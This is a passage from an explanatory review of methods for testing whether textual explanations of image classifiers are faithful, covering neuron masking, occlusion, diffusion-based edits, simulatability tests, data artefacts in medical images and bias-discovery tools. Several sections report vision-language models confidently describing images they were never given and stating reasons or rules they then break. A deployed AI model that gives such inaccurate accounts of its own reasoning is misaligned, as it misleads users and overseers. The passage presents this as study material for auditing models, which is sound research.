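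When a classifier uses a feature that experts don't recognise, the next step is to find out what else varies with it. Lang and colleagues' panel compared each such feature with the medical literature, with other characteristics such as age and sex, and with how the pictures got into the dataset. If the feature still predicts the disease in patients from other clinics after researchers have allowed for these factors, it deserves a medical study.

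If an explanation cites a feature that neither experts nor the classifier use, the text generator is probably at fault. An example would be an explanation that calls a bird a grebe because of its "webbed feet", when experts don't identify grebes that way and the classifier ignored the feet.

The easiest error to miss is citing a feature that experts recognise but the classifier doesn't use, such as the red eye in the invented grebe example. Consulting more experts, or better ones, wouldn't catch this error, because they would only approve the feature with more confidence.

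## How can one test whether the classifier used the feature named?

Finding out which features a classifier used requires changing the classifier or the picture and recording what happens to the output. An expert's approval of the explanation gives no information about this, because the expert would accept "because it has a red eye" whichever classifier had produced the label.

*Causality and scientific explanation of artificial intelligence systems in biomedicine* (Boge and Mosig, 2024) explains the difference using computer scientist Judea Pearl's "ladder of causation". The lowest rung is association, such as when red eyes and the label "western grebe" tend to occur together. The middle rung is intervention, which means changing one thing and observing the effect on another, as a randomised drug trial does. The top rung is the counterfactual, or what would have happened in a particular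 case if one thing had been different.

The top rung is hard to reach in medicine because nobody can treat the same patient twice from the same starting point, but an auditor can easily run a photograph through a classifier, repaint the eye, and run it through the same network again. The result concerns only the classifier. Boge and Mosig point out that nobody can alter a patient's tissue to match an edited image, so an edit that changes the classifier's output from "benign" to "malignant" is not evidence about what causes cancer or what it looks like.

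### Switching off neurons

If we know which neurons respond to the feature an explanation names, we can mask them (switch them off) and measure how far the class score falls.

Wojciechowski, Lango and Dušek (2024), in *Faithful and Plausible Natural Language Explanations for Image Classification*, built explanations that suit this test. Their pipeline explains the labels of ResNet18, a small ImageNet classifier, in four steps:

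1. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the class score back through the network and divides it among the neurons, picks the ten most influential ones.
2. A program called MILAN gives each neuron a short label, such as "water", by captioning the training pictures that activate it most.
3. The pipeline records where in the photograph each neuron was active, on a grid of nine cells.
4. GPT-4 turns the labels and positions into a few sentences.

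For a photograph labelled "lakeside", the text mentioned water in the lower half, volcanoes and mountains in the upper half, and walkways at the bottom left.

Annotators read an explanation and then chose up to five neurons they thought were most influential from a list with MILAN's labels. Wojciechowski and colleagues masked the chosen neurons and ran the classifier again. With the pipeline's explanations, the label changed in 66% of cases and the probability of the original class fell by 0.34 on average. The figures were 19% and 0.07 with explanations from NLX-GPT, and 20% and 0.06 with those from an older captioning program. With the pipeline's explanations, the probability also kept falling as each extra neuron was masked, while with the other explanations nearly all of the small effect came from the first neuron.

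This is good evidence that the text leads readers to neurons that matter. But the comparison favors the pipeline, because its text and the list of neurons share a vocabulary. An annotator who reads "water" only has to find "water" in the list, while a reader of an NLX-GPT explanation has to guess MILAN's wording for the same feature. TEXTER had a similar advantage when it was scored against its own concept images.

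The test also does not check MILAN's labels. Suppose a neuron responds to anything blue but MILAN calls it "water". The explanation mentions water, the annotator picks "water", and masking the neuron lowers the probability of "lakeside", so the explanation passes the test even though it names the wrong feature. Checking the label requires a separate experiment, such as showing the network a blue wall. GPT-4 also introduces errors. Annotators found that 8% of its texts contained something absent from the input and 44% left something out, though GPT-4 had been instructed to summarise.

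The size of the fall can overstate or understate how much the classifier relied on the feature. Switching off several neurons puts the network in a state that did not occur in training, so part of the fall may come from general disruption. Switching off the same number of other, equally active neurons would give a baseline. A small fall may only mean that another neuron carries the same information.

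### Covering the named region

One can test an explanation without access to the network's neurons by covering part of the picture. Wojciechowski and colleagues asked annotators to cover the parts that an explanation referred to with white rectangles, up to half of the picture's area. In a second version, the annotators left those parts visible and covered the rest.

| Source of the explanation | Label changed with the named parts covered | Label changed with everything else covered |
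|---|---|---|
| Captioning program | 50% | 80% |
| NLX-GPT | 60% | 84% |
| Wojciechowski and colleagues' pipeline | 88% | 66% |

A faithful explanation should have a high figure in the middle column and a low one in the right column. The pipeline did best on both, but the classifier still changed its label in two cases out of three when all the named parts were visible. Either the text omits important evidence or white rectangles disturb the classifier wherever they are placed. The second possibility is serious because this ResNet18 was right for only 41.4% of ImageNet pictures, so its labels may be easy to change. The pipeline's explanations are also longer than the others and mention more places, which may have led annotators to cover more of the picture.

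Covering the region named in Rio-Torto and colleagues' chest X-ray explanations nearly always changed the diagnosis, whichever version of their system wrote the text. The diagnosis's score changed most for the generator trained on radiologists' sentences, which they had expected to be less faithful: by 0.565, compared with 0.32 to 0.33 for the two final versions of the new system. But that generator also had its own separately trained classifier, which could account for some of the difference.

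Such figures need to be compared with those for other regions of the same size. *Attention Without Grounding* (2026) uses such controls for heat maps on chest X-rays. It compares a map's overlap with the marked finding to its overlap with a shifted box, a distant box and a box of random size. Separately, it covers each of the picture's 256 patches in turn to test whether the highlighted patches affect the output most. Every medical vision-language model in the study failed at least one test, while the ordinary X-ray classifiers passed them all. The same controls would work for a region named in a sentence.

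Even a well-controlled covering test shares the main weakness of attribution maps, because a rectangle over the grebe's eye also hides part of the black cap.

### Editing one attribute

Generative image editors can change the colour of the eye and leave the rest of the bird alone, at least in principle. DiffEx, the method of Kazimi, Allada and Yanardag, in *Explaining in Diffusion*, uses this to rank named attributes by their effect on a classifier. A vision-language model looks at a few pictures from the domain and writes a list of attributes in levels, such as beak, then beak colour, then yellow or black. An editor based on the image generator Stable Diffusion XL then applies one attribute at a time to N pictures. If C(x, y) is the classifier's score for class y on picture x, and g(x, s) is the picture after an edit with attribute s, the attribute's influence is

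I(s) = | (1/N) Σ C(g(x_i, s), y) − (1/N) Σ C(x_i, y) |

An attribute's influence is the average score after the edit minus the average score before it. For a classifier of bird species, the influential attributes included upperpart colour, beak shape and eye colour. For a classifier that separates cats from dogs, adding a collar pushed the output towards "dog", probably because more of the dogs in the training pictures wore collars.

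The formula loses some information. If an edit raises the score by 0.3 in half of the pictures and lowers it by 0.3 in the other half, the influence is 0, although the feature matters in every picture. The absolute value also removes the sign, so the number alone doesn't show whether a feature counts for or against the class. Reporting the change for each picture avoids both problems.

A bigger difficulty is that the edits change more than they should. Fifty people compared pictures before and after editing and rated, from 1 to 5, how well the edit left everything else unchanged. The average was 3.16 for birds and 3.20 for faces. If the editor makes a bird's eye brown and slightly blurs the feathers around it, either change could cause a fall in the classifier's score. The preprint, *Explaining in Diffusion* (2024), acknowledges that entangled edits can confound the scores, and that the list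 of attributes may miss important ones in specialised fields.

Kazimi and colleagues also report that people identified the edited attribute 88.4% of the time with DiffEx, compared with 53% for Grad-CAM. According to the preprint, the 35 participants chose the attribute from four options, and in the DiffEx condition they saw its name next to the picture. The result therefore provides little evidence that the edits are clear, and none about whether the classifier uses the attribute.

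### Letting the classifier guide the edit

An auditor can also choose the class first and have a generator find a small change to the picture that makes the classifier assign that class. Ilanchezian, Boreiko and colleagues (2025), in *Development and validation of an AI algorithm*, did this for photographs of the retina. Their classifier detects diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that causes small bleeds and fatty deposits. A diffusion model, which creates pictures by removing noise step by step, redraws the photograph while the classifier's gradients steer it towards "healthy" or "diseased". A penalty keeps the result close to the original. Because the output is a picture, somebody still has to describe the change in words, as the dermatologists did in DeGrave and colleagues' study.

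Ilanchezian and colleagues tested whether the generated images looked real. Six ophthalmologists and four AI researchers each saw sets of three photographs, two real and one generated, and had 20 seconds to examine them before picking out the generated one. They picked correctly 36.3% of the time, close to the 33.3% expected from guessing. With an older editing method, the ophthalmologists picked correctly about 90% of the time. Realistic edits matter because a classifier may react to an edited image's unnatural appearance rather than to the feature being tested.

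In another test, five ophthalmologists graded 20 real and 20 generated photographs as healthy or diseased. They were right about 81% of the real photographs and 78% of the generated ones. Most participants had already taken these generated photographs for real, so 78% probably overstates the figure for typical edits. Edits to OCT scans, which show the retina in cross-section, were less convincing. Ophthalmologists spotted two thirds of the edits meant to look healthy, partly because the generator filled in the damage without restoring the retina's normal thickness.

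None of this establishes that the classifier used the lesions that the edits added or removed. The classifier's own gradients were too weak to produce clear lesions in healthy eyes, so Ilanchezian and colleagues combined them with gradients from a second classifier. The second classifier was trained to resist small disturbances and was less accurate (74.4% balanced accuracy against 80.7%). The generator also influenced the edits, since it removed lesions from diseased eyes even under the original classifier's weak guidance, and altered the blood vessels too when the penalty was looser. An edited picture can therefore contain changes that do not affect the original classifier's output. To identify them, one would have to apply the changes separately, for example by adding only the bleeds and leaving the vessels unchanged, and run the original classifier on each version.

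### Can a reader predict the output?

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), a paper about language models, proposes that reading a faithful explanation should make someone better at predicting what the model will do with similar inputs. This criterion combines well with the edits above.

Suppose a classifier gives a photograph of a grebe on a lake a probability of 0.95 for "western grebe", and the explanation is "because of the red eye". A reader who believes this will predict that a brown eye lowers the probability a lot and that a new background hardly affects it. An auditor makes the edits and gets these invented results:

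| Edit | Probability of "western grebe" | Fall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | – |
| Red eye changed to brown | 0.93 | 0.02 |
| Lake changed to grass | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| Lake changed to a different lake | 0.93 | 0.02 |
| Brown eye and grass together | 0.52 | 0.43 |

Both predictions were wrong, so "because of the red eye" does not explain this output. Someone given the explanation "because it is on the water" would have predicted both results correctly.

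Probabilities are compressed near 1, so a fall of 0.02 might hide a real effect. Converting them to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), removes this compression. The brown eye then lowers the value by 0.36, from 2.94 to 2.59, and the grass lowers it by 2.74, to 0.20. The eye looks somewhat more important than before, but the background still has almost eight times its effect.

The auditor also swapped in a different lake with the same editing tool, to check whether the grass picture scored lower merely because it looked pasted together. The new lake lowered the score by only 0.02, so the editing itself explains little of the 0.40 drop. Repeating the test with another editor, or with real photographs of grebes on land if any exist, would make the case stronger.

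Correlated features are harder to deal with. Replacing the lake also removes the bird's reflection, which the classifier may have used. The auditor can keep the water and erase the reflection, but every such edit takes the picture further from the training set, where grebes, water and reflections always occurred together. The classifier's response to a grebe on grass matters if users will submit such pictures. Otherwise, the auditor should stick to changes that do occur, such as calm or choppy water.

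Finally, the eye could be backup evidence. If either the eye or the lake were enough for a confident label, changing one of them would have little effect as long as the other remained. In the last row of the table, changing both lowers the probability by 0.43, about the sum of the falls from changing each alone, so the eye has little effect even without the lake. If the probability had dropped to 0.10, the eye would have mattered as backup. Kazimi and colleagues found such a case in a classifier of age. Changing lip colour or eye make-up alone barely affected its output, but changing both shifted it strongly towards younger.

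The classifier might still use the eye when the bill or the black cap is missing. Ten features have 45 pairs and 1,024 combinations, so testing every combination soon becomes impractical. DiffEx saves time by building combinations only from attributes that already have a strong effect, so it can miss a pair of attributes that have an effect only together.

### What can spoil a prediction test

Asking people for predictions is slow, so researchers often use a language model as the reader. *ConSim* (2025) describes a three-phase procedure. The reader first receives a description of the task and a general explanation of the classifier, then studies some examples with the classifier's outputs, and then predicts its outputs for new examples without further explanation. The score is the share of correct predictions.

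Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, found that this score can be high even when the explanations contribute little. They tested text classifiers, choosing the new examples so that the classifier was right on half of them. A reader who always gave the correct answer would therefore score 0.5. Readers given only the task description and the class names scored above 0.7 on several datasets, so they predicted at least 40% of the classifier's errors (0.2 / 0.5) without any explanation. Adding explanations changed the predictions little. For example, a concept described with "D.D.S., Dentistry, teeth" helped no more with the label "dentist" than one described with "Scholarship, Ph.D., Professor".

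Hiding the class names behind labels such as "Class_0" is meant to prevent this, but it lets an explanation score well just by revealing the names. Poché and colleagues tested an "explanation" that did only that, and it beat every genuine method. They recommend including it as a baseline and oversampling the classifier's errors.

The same leak probably affects the X-ray explanations of Rio-Torto and colleagues. They asked a medical vision-language model to recover the classifier's diagnosis. Its answer matched the classifier's 79.9% of the time when it was given the image alone, 86.9% with the image and the explanation, and 91.2% with the explanation alone. Adding the image would be unlikely to lower agreement unless the text revealed the diagnosis, and one explanation they print does contain it ("atelectasis or scarring").

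For birds, the solution is to ask for predictions on pictures where the possible reasons, such as eye color and background, would lead to different outputs. Almost anyone would predict "western grebe" for another grebe on a lake, but predicting the outputs for a brown-eyed grebe on a lake and a red-eyed grebe on grass requires knowing which feature the classifier uses.

### Do vision-language models' reasons depend on the image?

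For a general multimodal model that gives the label and the reason together, an even simpler intervention is to remove the image. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models questions about images without supplying the images. The models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, described visual details without any sign of doubt more than 60% of the time on average. Instructions common in evaluations raised this rate to 90–100% for most models. When asked about a missing skin photograph, Gemini 3 Pro often diagnosed melanoma.

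On six standard benchmarks, four leading models kept 70–80% of their usual accuracy without the images. Asadi and colleagues also trained a small text-only language model to answer questions about chest X-rays. It outperformed the leading multimodal models and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average, and some of its written reasons were indistinguishable from the reference explanations.

These results show that such a reason doesn't prove the model examined the image. They don't show that models ignore the images they receive. Part of the accuracy without images comes from lucky guesses and clues in the questions, and the models scored higher with the images. *Mirage Probes* (2026) compares a model's responses to the same question with and without the image, because the response with the image isn't enough to tell whether the image contributed.

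A more demanding version of the test replaces the image with the wrong one. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) gave models either a blank image or a real scan of the right kind but not the one in question. Models treated these as valid evidence in 45% to 88% of cases. Training lowered the range to 3–18%, and the remaining failures involved wrong scans, not blank images. Training also made the models sometimes refuse to answer about valid images.

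Even if the image contributes to the answer, the feature in the stated reason may not. In *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations*, Ding, Vasa and Ramadwar (2025) used an image editor to change the feature that a model cited, then asked the model the same question again. A judge model gave a point only if the new answer was consistent with the edit and the new explanation referred to it. Over 120 examples, average scores ranged from 0.435 for Llama 3.2 Vision to 0.674 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

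Judging the answers is difficult. In an example from the editor's instructions, a model calls a man in a white coat a doctor and gives the stethoscope round his neck as the reason. The edit replaces the stethoscope with headphones, but the man still wears the coat, so "doctor" remains a sensible answer even if the stethoscope contributed to the original one. Using a different model to choose the edits and judge the answers lowered Gemini's score from 0.674 to 0.555, a bigger difference than the gap between most of the models tested.

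Nemitz, Eickhoff and colleagues (2026), in *When to Call an Apple Red*, avoided the need for a judge by first having models state a rule, such as what share of an object's pixels must be red for the object to count as red. The models then named the colours of partly filled line drawings. GPT-5-mini broke its own rule in nearly 60% of cases for objects with a typical colour. In one response it set the threshold at 50%, noted that an apple was mostly white, and still called it red. Four of the five models sometimes named a colour for drawings that contained none. The models kept to their rules better for plain shapes, which have no typical colour, so general knowledge about the objects seems to have overridden both the picture and the rule. In the same way, a model could mention a grebe's red eye from general knowledge about grebes.

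Nemitz and colleagues contrast this with 173 human participants, whom they describe as faithful to their rules. That conclusion depends on allowing for human error. Participants said that about 52–60% of the pixels should be coloured but switched their answers at about 26–33%. Measured against the stated figure, their faithfulness fell to around 30% for the most ambiguous drawings. Nemitz and colleagues attribute this to people's tendency to overestimate how much of a picture is coloured. That explanation does not apply to GPT-5-mini, whose estimates were close to the true percentages.

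Models are also poor at predicting their own behaviour. Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026), in *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*, gave ten models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, only part of the material for a task, such as a film's poster without its plot summary. Each model gave an answer and predicted what it would answer with the missing part restored. In the film-genre task, restoring the missing part changed a median of 70.1% of the answers. The median predicted rate of change was at most 9.6% in each of the four tasks.

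Some of this gap comes from the set-up. A film can have several genres, and adding or dropping one counted as a change. The prompt also told models that repeating the current answer was normal if the missing input would add nothing. When Javadov and colleagues removed that hint for two models, the median predicted change for films rose from 10.3% to 32.0%, which was still too low. When the models had both inputs, their reports implied that for 48.8% of the films, the plot summary alone would have produced the same answer and the poster alone would not. In the actual runs, this was true of only 25.5%.

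Another test is to edit the written reasoning. *Position, Not Provenance* (2026) changes details in a medical model's reasoning, such as left to right or mild to severe, feeds the altered text back to the model, and checks whether the answer changes to match. If it does, the reasoning has some influence on the answer, unlike a justification written afterwards. But the detail could still have been made up, even if the answer depends on it. If a model's account of a diagnosis "because of an opacity in the left lung" is faithful, removing the opacity from the scan should change the reasoning, and changing the reasoning should change the diagnosis.

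## How do data artefacts damage both the classifier and its explanations?

A data artefact is something in a picture that comes from how it was taken or processed, such as an ink mark on the skin, rather than from the thing being classified. If an artefact occurs more often with one label than with others, training rewards the classifier for using it. The classifier then fails on pictures taken differently, and its explanation may not reveal why.

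Suppose a hospital supplies photographs of 1,000 malignant and 1,000 benign skin lesions. Its doctors use ink to mark the lesions that worry them, so marks appear on 70% of the malignant lesions and 10% of the benign ones. The rule "a mark means malignant" classifies 700 malignant and 900 benign lesions correctly, an accuracy of 80%. At a second clinic, which has equal numbers of malignant and benign lesions, doctors mark 30% of each. The rule classifies 30% of the malignant and 70% of the benign lesions correctly there, so its accuracy is 50%, no better than chance.

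A classifier could also use the lesion itself. Suppose that 70% of malignant and 30% of benign lesions have an irregular border, at both clinics, and that the border has no connection with the ink within either group. A mark is seven times as common on malignant lesions, so it multiplies the odds of malignancy by 7. The absence of a mark multiplies them by 30/90, or 1/3. An irregular border multiplies them by 7/3 and a regular one by 3/7. The best possible use of both cues on the hospital's pictures gives these results:

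| Ink mark | Border | Odds of malignancy | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Irregular | 7 × 7/3 = 16.3 | 94% |
| Yes | Regular | 7 × 3/7 = 3 | 75% |
| No | Irregular | 1/3 × 7/3 = 0.78 | 44% |
| No | Regular | 1/3 × 3/7 = 0.14 | 13% |

The border affects the classifier's predicted probability, but never enough to change the label, which depends on the ink. This classifier is right half the time at the second clinic, while one that used only the border would be right 70% of the time at either clinic.

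Now take a harmless mole with a regular border and a purple mark beside it. The classifier labels it malignant, and three explainers give their reasons:

- A text generator trained on doctors' sentences writes "irregular border", because doctors often write that about malignant lesions.
- A method whose concept bank lacks "marker" returns the closest phrase it has, "blue-grey colour".
- A method whose bank includes "ink mark" returns "ink mark".

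Of the three, only "ink mark" exposes the shortcut. It is also the only one a dermatologist would reject as a sign of cancer, since irregular borders and blue-grey areas both occur in melanomas.

### Artefacts in real medical pictures

Marks like these are common. In *Toward Artifact-Free Dermoscopy*, Wegley, Hoog and colleagues (2026) went through the 25,331 pictures in ISIC 2019, a standard collection of skin lesions photographed through a dermatoscope. They found ink on 621 pictures (2.5%), rulers in 3,445 (14%) and vignetting, a darkening towards the edges, in 9,187 (36%). They don't break the counts down by diagnosis, so we can't tell from them how much these artefacts could help a classifier predict the diagnosis.

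Other evidence suggests that classifiers can gain a lot of accuracy from artefacts. *CAMEO* (2026) cites an experiment by Bissoto and colleagues in which skin-lesion classifiers stayed accurate after the researchers removed the lesion from the picture. The rest of the picture, such as rulers, ink, hair or the frame, must have carried information about the diagnosis. *CAMEO* itself uses attribution maps to decide which part of each picture to reuse in new training pictures. The maps kept highlighting a ruler in the upper right corner, so without a correction the method would have copied the ruler into the new pictures.

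Differences between hospitals can do similar damage. The developers of MONET, a model that matches skin pictures with medical terms, trained classifiers on pictures from Vienna and from Barcelona and tested each on both. They measured performance with AUROC, the probability that a random malignant picture scores higher than a random benign one (0.5 is chance). The Vienna classifier scored 0.885 on new pictures from Vienna but 0.707 on Barcelona's. The Barcelona classifier fell from 0.844 on Barcelona's pictures to 0.741 on Vienna's. Redder pictures tended to be benign in Vienna's collection and malignant in Barcelona's. In one group of reddish Barcelona pictures, the Vienna classifier missed 55 of 74 malignant lesions, as one would expect if it had learned to treat redness as a sign that a lesion is benign. Redness may not explain the whole drop, though, because about half of Barcelona's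 lesions were malignant, compared with 18% of Vienna's.

Many published results would not reveal such a drop. In *Automated Skin Lesion and Cancer Detection Using Computer Vision*, a review of 125 studies, Sonune, Ramanathan and colleagues (2026) point out that high scores usually come from curated collections and from test pictures that share a source with the training pictures.

In chest X-rays, the best-known artefact is the chest drain, a tube that lets trapped air out of the chest of a patient with a pneumothorax (a collapsed lung). Doctors insert it after diagnosing the condition, so a classifier that detects drains finds patients who are already being treated and can miss those who still need help.

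Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, trained a classifier on data in which 75% of patients with a pneumothorax had a drain, compared with 25% of those without a pneumothorax. They then tested it on one set of pictures where only the patients with a pneumothorax had drains, and on another where only the patients without a pneumothorax had them. Its AUROC was 0.995 on the first set and 0.226 on the second, which is far worse than guessing. In the second set, the classifier usually gave a healthy lung with a drain a higher score than a collapsed lung without one. The two sets contained only 100 pictures altogether, but the gap is large enough to leave little doubt that the classifier relied on the drains.

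### Is the classifier at fault, or the explainer?

When a textual explanation mentions a chest drain, the classifier often did use the drain, and the explanation is correct even if it sounds odd to a doctor. But an explanation can also mention or omit an artefact for reasons unrelated to the classifier.

Training a text generator on human-written reasons keeps artefacts out of its explanations. Radiologists often mention tubes and drains when they describe a scan, but none would write that a lung has collapsed because the patient has a drain. A generator trained on radiologists' reasons, such as those in MIMIC-NLE, therefore learns little about artefacts and will cite an accepted clinical sign instead. Wickramanayake and colleagues' cardinal is a measured example of the same mismatch without an artefact, since its crown mattered more to the classifier than its face patch.

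An explainer can also add an artefact that the classifier ignored. Translating the classifier's features into a joint image-text space can bring in concepts that merely correlate with those features, so a classifier that recognises a pneumothorax from the edge of the lung may still get the explanation "chest drain". Medical versions of CLIP are at risk of this. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, cite research in which six CLIP-type models all did better on chest X-rays with drains than on those without.

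Their own results for one of these models, MedCLIP, are less clear. A simple classifier they trained on MedCLIP's image features had an AUROC of 0.840 for patients with drains and 0.812 for patients without. An older network had scored 0.940 and 0.770 on images from the same collection. The smaller gap might mean MedCLIP relies less on drains, but it is weak evidence either way. If every patient in a group has a drain, the drain can't help rank them, so a comparison within each group doesn't directly measure the shortcut. Kina and Petersen's reversed test set does measure it directly. The drain labels were also unreliable. Another program had marked which of the healthy patients had drains, and when Pedersen and colleagues examined five images by eye, three labelled "no drain" contained one.

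To help tell these cases apart, an auditor can train a second classifier on data in which the artefact is equally common in every class, then run the same explainer on both classifiers. If the explainer returns "chest drain" for both, the phrase probably comes from the explainer. If it returns the phrase only for the original classifier, that classifier probably does use the drain as a shortcut.

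### The pictures used to produce the explanation

Many explainers need an additional set of pictures, called a probe dataset, to connect a classifier's internal features with words. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023) found in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* that the choice of probe dataset can change the explanation completely. They explained a single classifier of scenes, such as bedrooms and cornfields, using two probe datasets, ADE20k and Pascal, in which people had already labelled the objects.

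One method names each neuron after the object that activates it most. Of 123 neurons, 60 got very different names with the ADE20k dataset than with Pascal. Neuron 239, for example, was named "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal. A second method explains a class by listing the objects that best predict the classifier's output. With ADE20k, the top objects for "cornfield" were field, plant, sky and streetlight. With Pascal, they were tyre, sky, dog, water and signboard. Dogs appear in 12% of Pascal's pictures and 0.5% of ADE20k's, which probably explains why only the Pascal list includes them. The classifier was the same throughout, so at least one explanation in each pair had to be misleading.

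A third method represents each object as a direction in the classifier's feature space. For the same object, the directions from the two datasets had an average cosine similarity of about 0.08, which means they were almost at right angles. Each direction still detected its object well in its own dataset, so an auditor who checked it only on the pictures used to derive it would find nothing wrong.

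The choice of probe pictures could also hide a classifier's reliance on ink marks. Suppose a neuron responds to anything purple. If the only purple things in the probe pictures are ink marks, the explainer names the neuron "ink". If the pictures contain no ink but many purple blood-vessel growths, it names the neuron "blood vessels", and the shortcut looks like a medically relevant feature. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend probe pictures that resemble the classifier's training data. Those pictures would include the ink, but they would also preserve the correlation between ink and cancer, so an explainer that relies on correlation could still confuse the two.

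They also found that the named features are often harder to recognise than the class they are supposed to explain. They trained simple detectors on a standard network's features and scored them on a scale adjusted for how common each thing is. The median score was 7.6% for objects and 37.5% for scenes. On the CUB bird photographs, it was 2.3% for attributes and 65.9% for species. If a network can hardly detect a toilet but easily recognises a bathroom, it is unlikely to recognise bathrooms by their toilets. A low score doesn't prove that the network ignores a particular feature, because a network can contain information that a simple detector fails to extract. But auditors can usefully run this check before they accept an explanation, such as that a network recognised a grebe by the colour of its eye.

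### Blurred and badly lit pictures

A text generator has less to describe in a poor picture and may invent details. In *Discovering and Mitigating Visual Biases through Keyword Explanation*, Kim, Mo and colleagues (2023) ran a captioning program on artificially damaged ImageNet pictures. For pictures with simulated frost, "window" became one of the most characteristic words. The frosted pictures looked as if they had been taken through a window, so the captions mentioned a window that wasn't there.

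Direct measurements of how blur or poor lighting changes a classifier's explanation are hard to find. Asadi and colleagues examined the extreme case, a missing image, and found that multimodal models often described details anyway. In *Explainable Image Quality Assessments in Teledermatological Photography*, up to 12 dermatologists looked at each of 36,509 photographs from a phone app. When a picture was too poor for a diagnosis, they labelled it "poor quality" and gave a reason, such as bad framing. Most text generators lack this option. An explainer that could return "the border is out of focus" would be more useful than one that always has to describe the border.

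### Planting a shortcut and looking for it in the text

A reliable way to test whether text reveals an artefact is to train a classifier that is known to use one. Nicolson, Gal and Noble (2024), in *TextCAVs*, did this with chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR. They removed from the training data every patient who had atelectasis but no support device (such as a tube or pacemaker), so every remaining patient with atelectasis also had a device.

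Their method, TextCAVs, measures how sensitive a class score is to a sentence:

1. Train a linear map h from the space of a CLIP-type medical model to the classifier's feature space, and a second map g in the other direction.
2. Embed a sentence c with the medical model's text encoder Ψ and convert it into the classifier's space, which gives v_c = h(Ψ(c)).
3. Multiply v_c by the gradient of the score for class k, which gives the sensitivity S = ∇_k · v_c.

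The second map is needed because no sentence comes with a matching vector in the classifier's space. Training therefore also requires that mapping a sentence through h and then back through g changes it little. With a linear head, the gradient is the same for every picture, so the method needs no picture to produce an explanation. It produces a task-level list of sentences, ranked by how much they raise the score.

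Nicolson and colleagues ranked 5,000 sentences from radiology reports for two classifiers, one trained on the ordinary data and one on the biased data. They then read the top 50 sentences for each class. These are the results for atelectasis:

| | Ordinary classifier | Biased classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Top sentences that mention a device | 13 of 50 | 44 of 50 |
| Top sentences that relate to atelectasis | 56% | 4% |
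| AUROC on ordinary test pictures | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| AUROC on test pictures with the same bias | – | 0.81 |

All five of the biased classifier's highest-ranked sentences were about tubes and other devices. The change did not extend to pleural effusion (fluid around the lung), which had not been tampered with, and every top sentence for it remained relevant under both classifiers. An ordinary accuracy check would have given much less warning, since the average AUROC over all five classes fell only from 0.83 to 0.81. On test images with the same bias, the biased classifier scored higher for atelectasis than the ordinary one.

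However, the experiment makes detection fairly easy, because the planted correlation was total and the sentences came from reports that routinely mention tubes. A list of sentences about moles might never mention ink. The 13 device sentences for the ordinary classifier are also hard to interpret. They could reflect a real shortcut in MIMIC-CXR, where sick patients tend to have more tubes, or noise from the maps or the gradient, as Nicolson and colleagues acknowledge. Some sentences also mention both a catheter and atelectasis, so their rank doesn't show which of the two mattered.

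TextCAVs has also had some success with shortcuts that its developers had not planted. It came third in a competition to find bugs hidden in ImageNet classifiers, and Nicolson and colleagues used it to identify all four secret bugs.

### Looking for words in the mistakes

Bias-to-Text (B2T), the method of Kim and colleagues, starts from the pictures a classifier gets wrong. For each class, a captioning program describes the misclassified pictures, and another program extracts the keywords that recur. CLIP then checks each keyword a by comparing its average similarity to the wrongly and correctly classified pictures of the class:

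score(a) = sim(a, wrong) − sim(a, correct)

A word such as "bird" fits both groups, so it scores near zero. On Waterbirds, "bamboo" scored 2.85 for the waterbird class because the classifier often failed on waterbirds in front of bamboo. B2T also returned "man" for a blond-hair classifier that had learned to associate blond hair with women. In ImageNet, it returned "flower" for ants that the classifier had labelled as bees. B2T found these words without a predefined list.

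Kim and colleagues report a correlation of −0.95 between the score and accuracy on the pictures that fit a keyword. But they use CLIP similarity both to calculate the score and to decide which pictures fit the keyword. If the misclassified pictures are more similar to "bamboo" than the correctly classified ones, the score has to be high and the measured accuracy low. The correlation shows that the two calculations agree, but it isn't independent evidence that bamboo causes the errors.

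B2T's keywords describe the exceptions to a shortcut. If the classifier's labels follow the ink, it misclassifies 300 malignant lesions, none of which has a mark. Captions describe what is in a picture, so they would hardly mention the absence of ink. The 100 misclassified benign lesions all have a mark, though, and the 900 correctly classified ones have none, so B2T could find the word "ink" among the benign errors if the captions mention it. *LADDER* (2024), by contrast, defines groups of errors by what is missing, such as pneumothorax patients without a chest tube.

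Looking at errors class by class is essential here. In *What could go wrong?*, Csurka, Hayes and colleagues (2024) propose to count a sentence as a description of failure when the classifier performs well below average on the pictures the sentence fits. They also measure how many pictures in a group of failures the sentence fits. By the first measure, "ink on the skin" doesn't qualify when all 2,000 lesions are taken together, because the classifier is right about 700 of the 800 marked lesions, or 87.5%, compared with its average of 80%. Yet it gets every marked benign lesion wrong, which becomes visible only when the benign lesions are examined separately.

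### Searching the data instead of the errors

If the test pictures contain no marked benign lesions, the classifier makes no mistakes that would reveal its reliance on the marks. Choi and Lim (2025) raise this objection to methods that start from errors in *ConceptScope*, and their system examines the training pictures directly instead. In ImageNet, about 75% of the pictures of leatherback turtles show a beach and only 15% were taken under water. An ImageNet test set of turtles on beaches would therefore not expose a classifier that had learned to recognise sand.

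ConceptScope uses a sparse autoencoder to split CLIP's image features into many separate visual features, which a multimodal model then describes in words. To find out whether a feature belongs to a class, the program measures how well CLIP matches the picture with the class name. It does this for the whole picture, for the picture with the feature's region blanked out, and for that region alone. For one picture, the two scores are

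necessity = match(whole) / match(without the feature)

sufficiency = match(feature alone) / match(whole)

The program averages the necessity and sufficiency scores over the class, then takes the mean of the two. Suppose that a turtle picture has a match of 0.30, which falls to 0.20 without the shell, and that the shell alone scores 0.27. Necessity is then 1.5, sufficiency is 0.9 and their mean is 1.2. If the match falls only to 0.29 without the beach, and the beach alone scores 0.15, the mean is about 0.77. The shell would count as a target feature and the beach as context. The program flags a context feature as a bias if it is unusually strong in the class.

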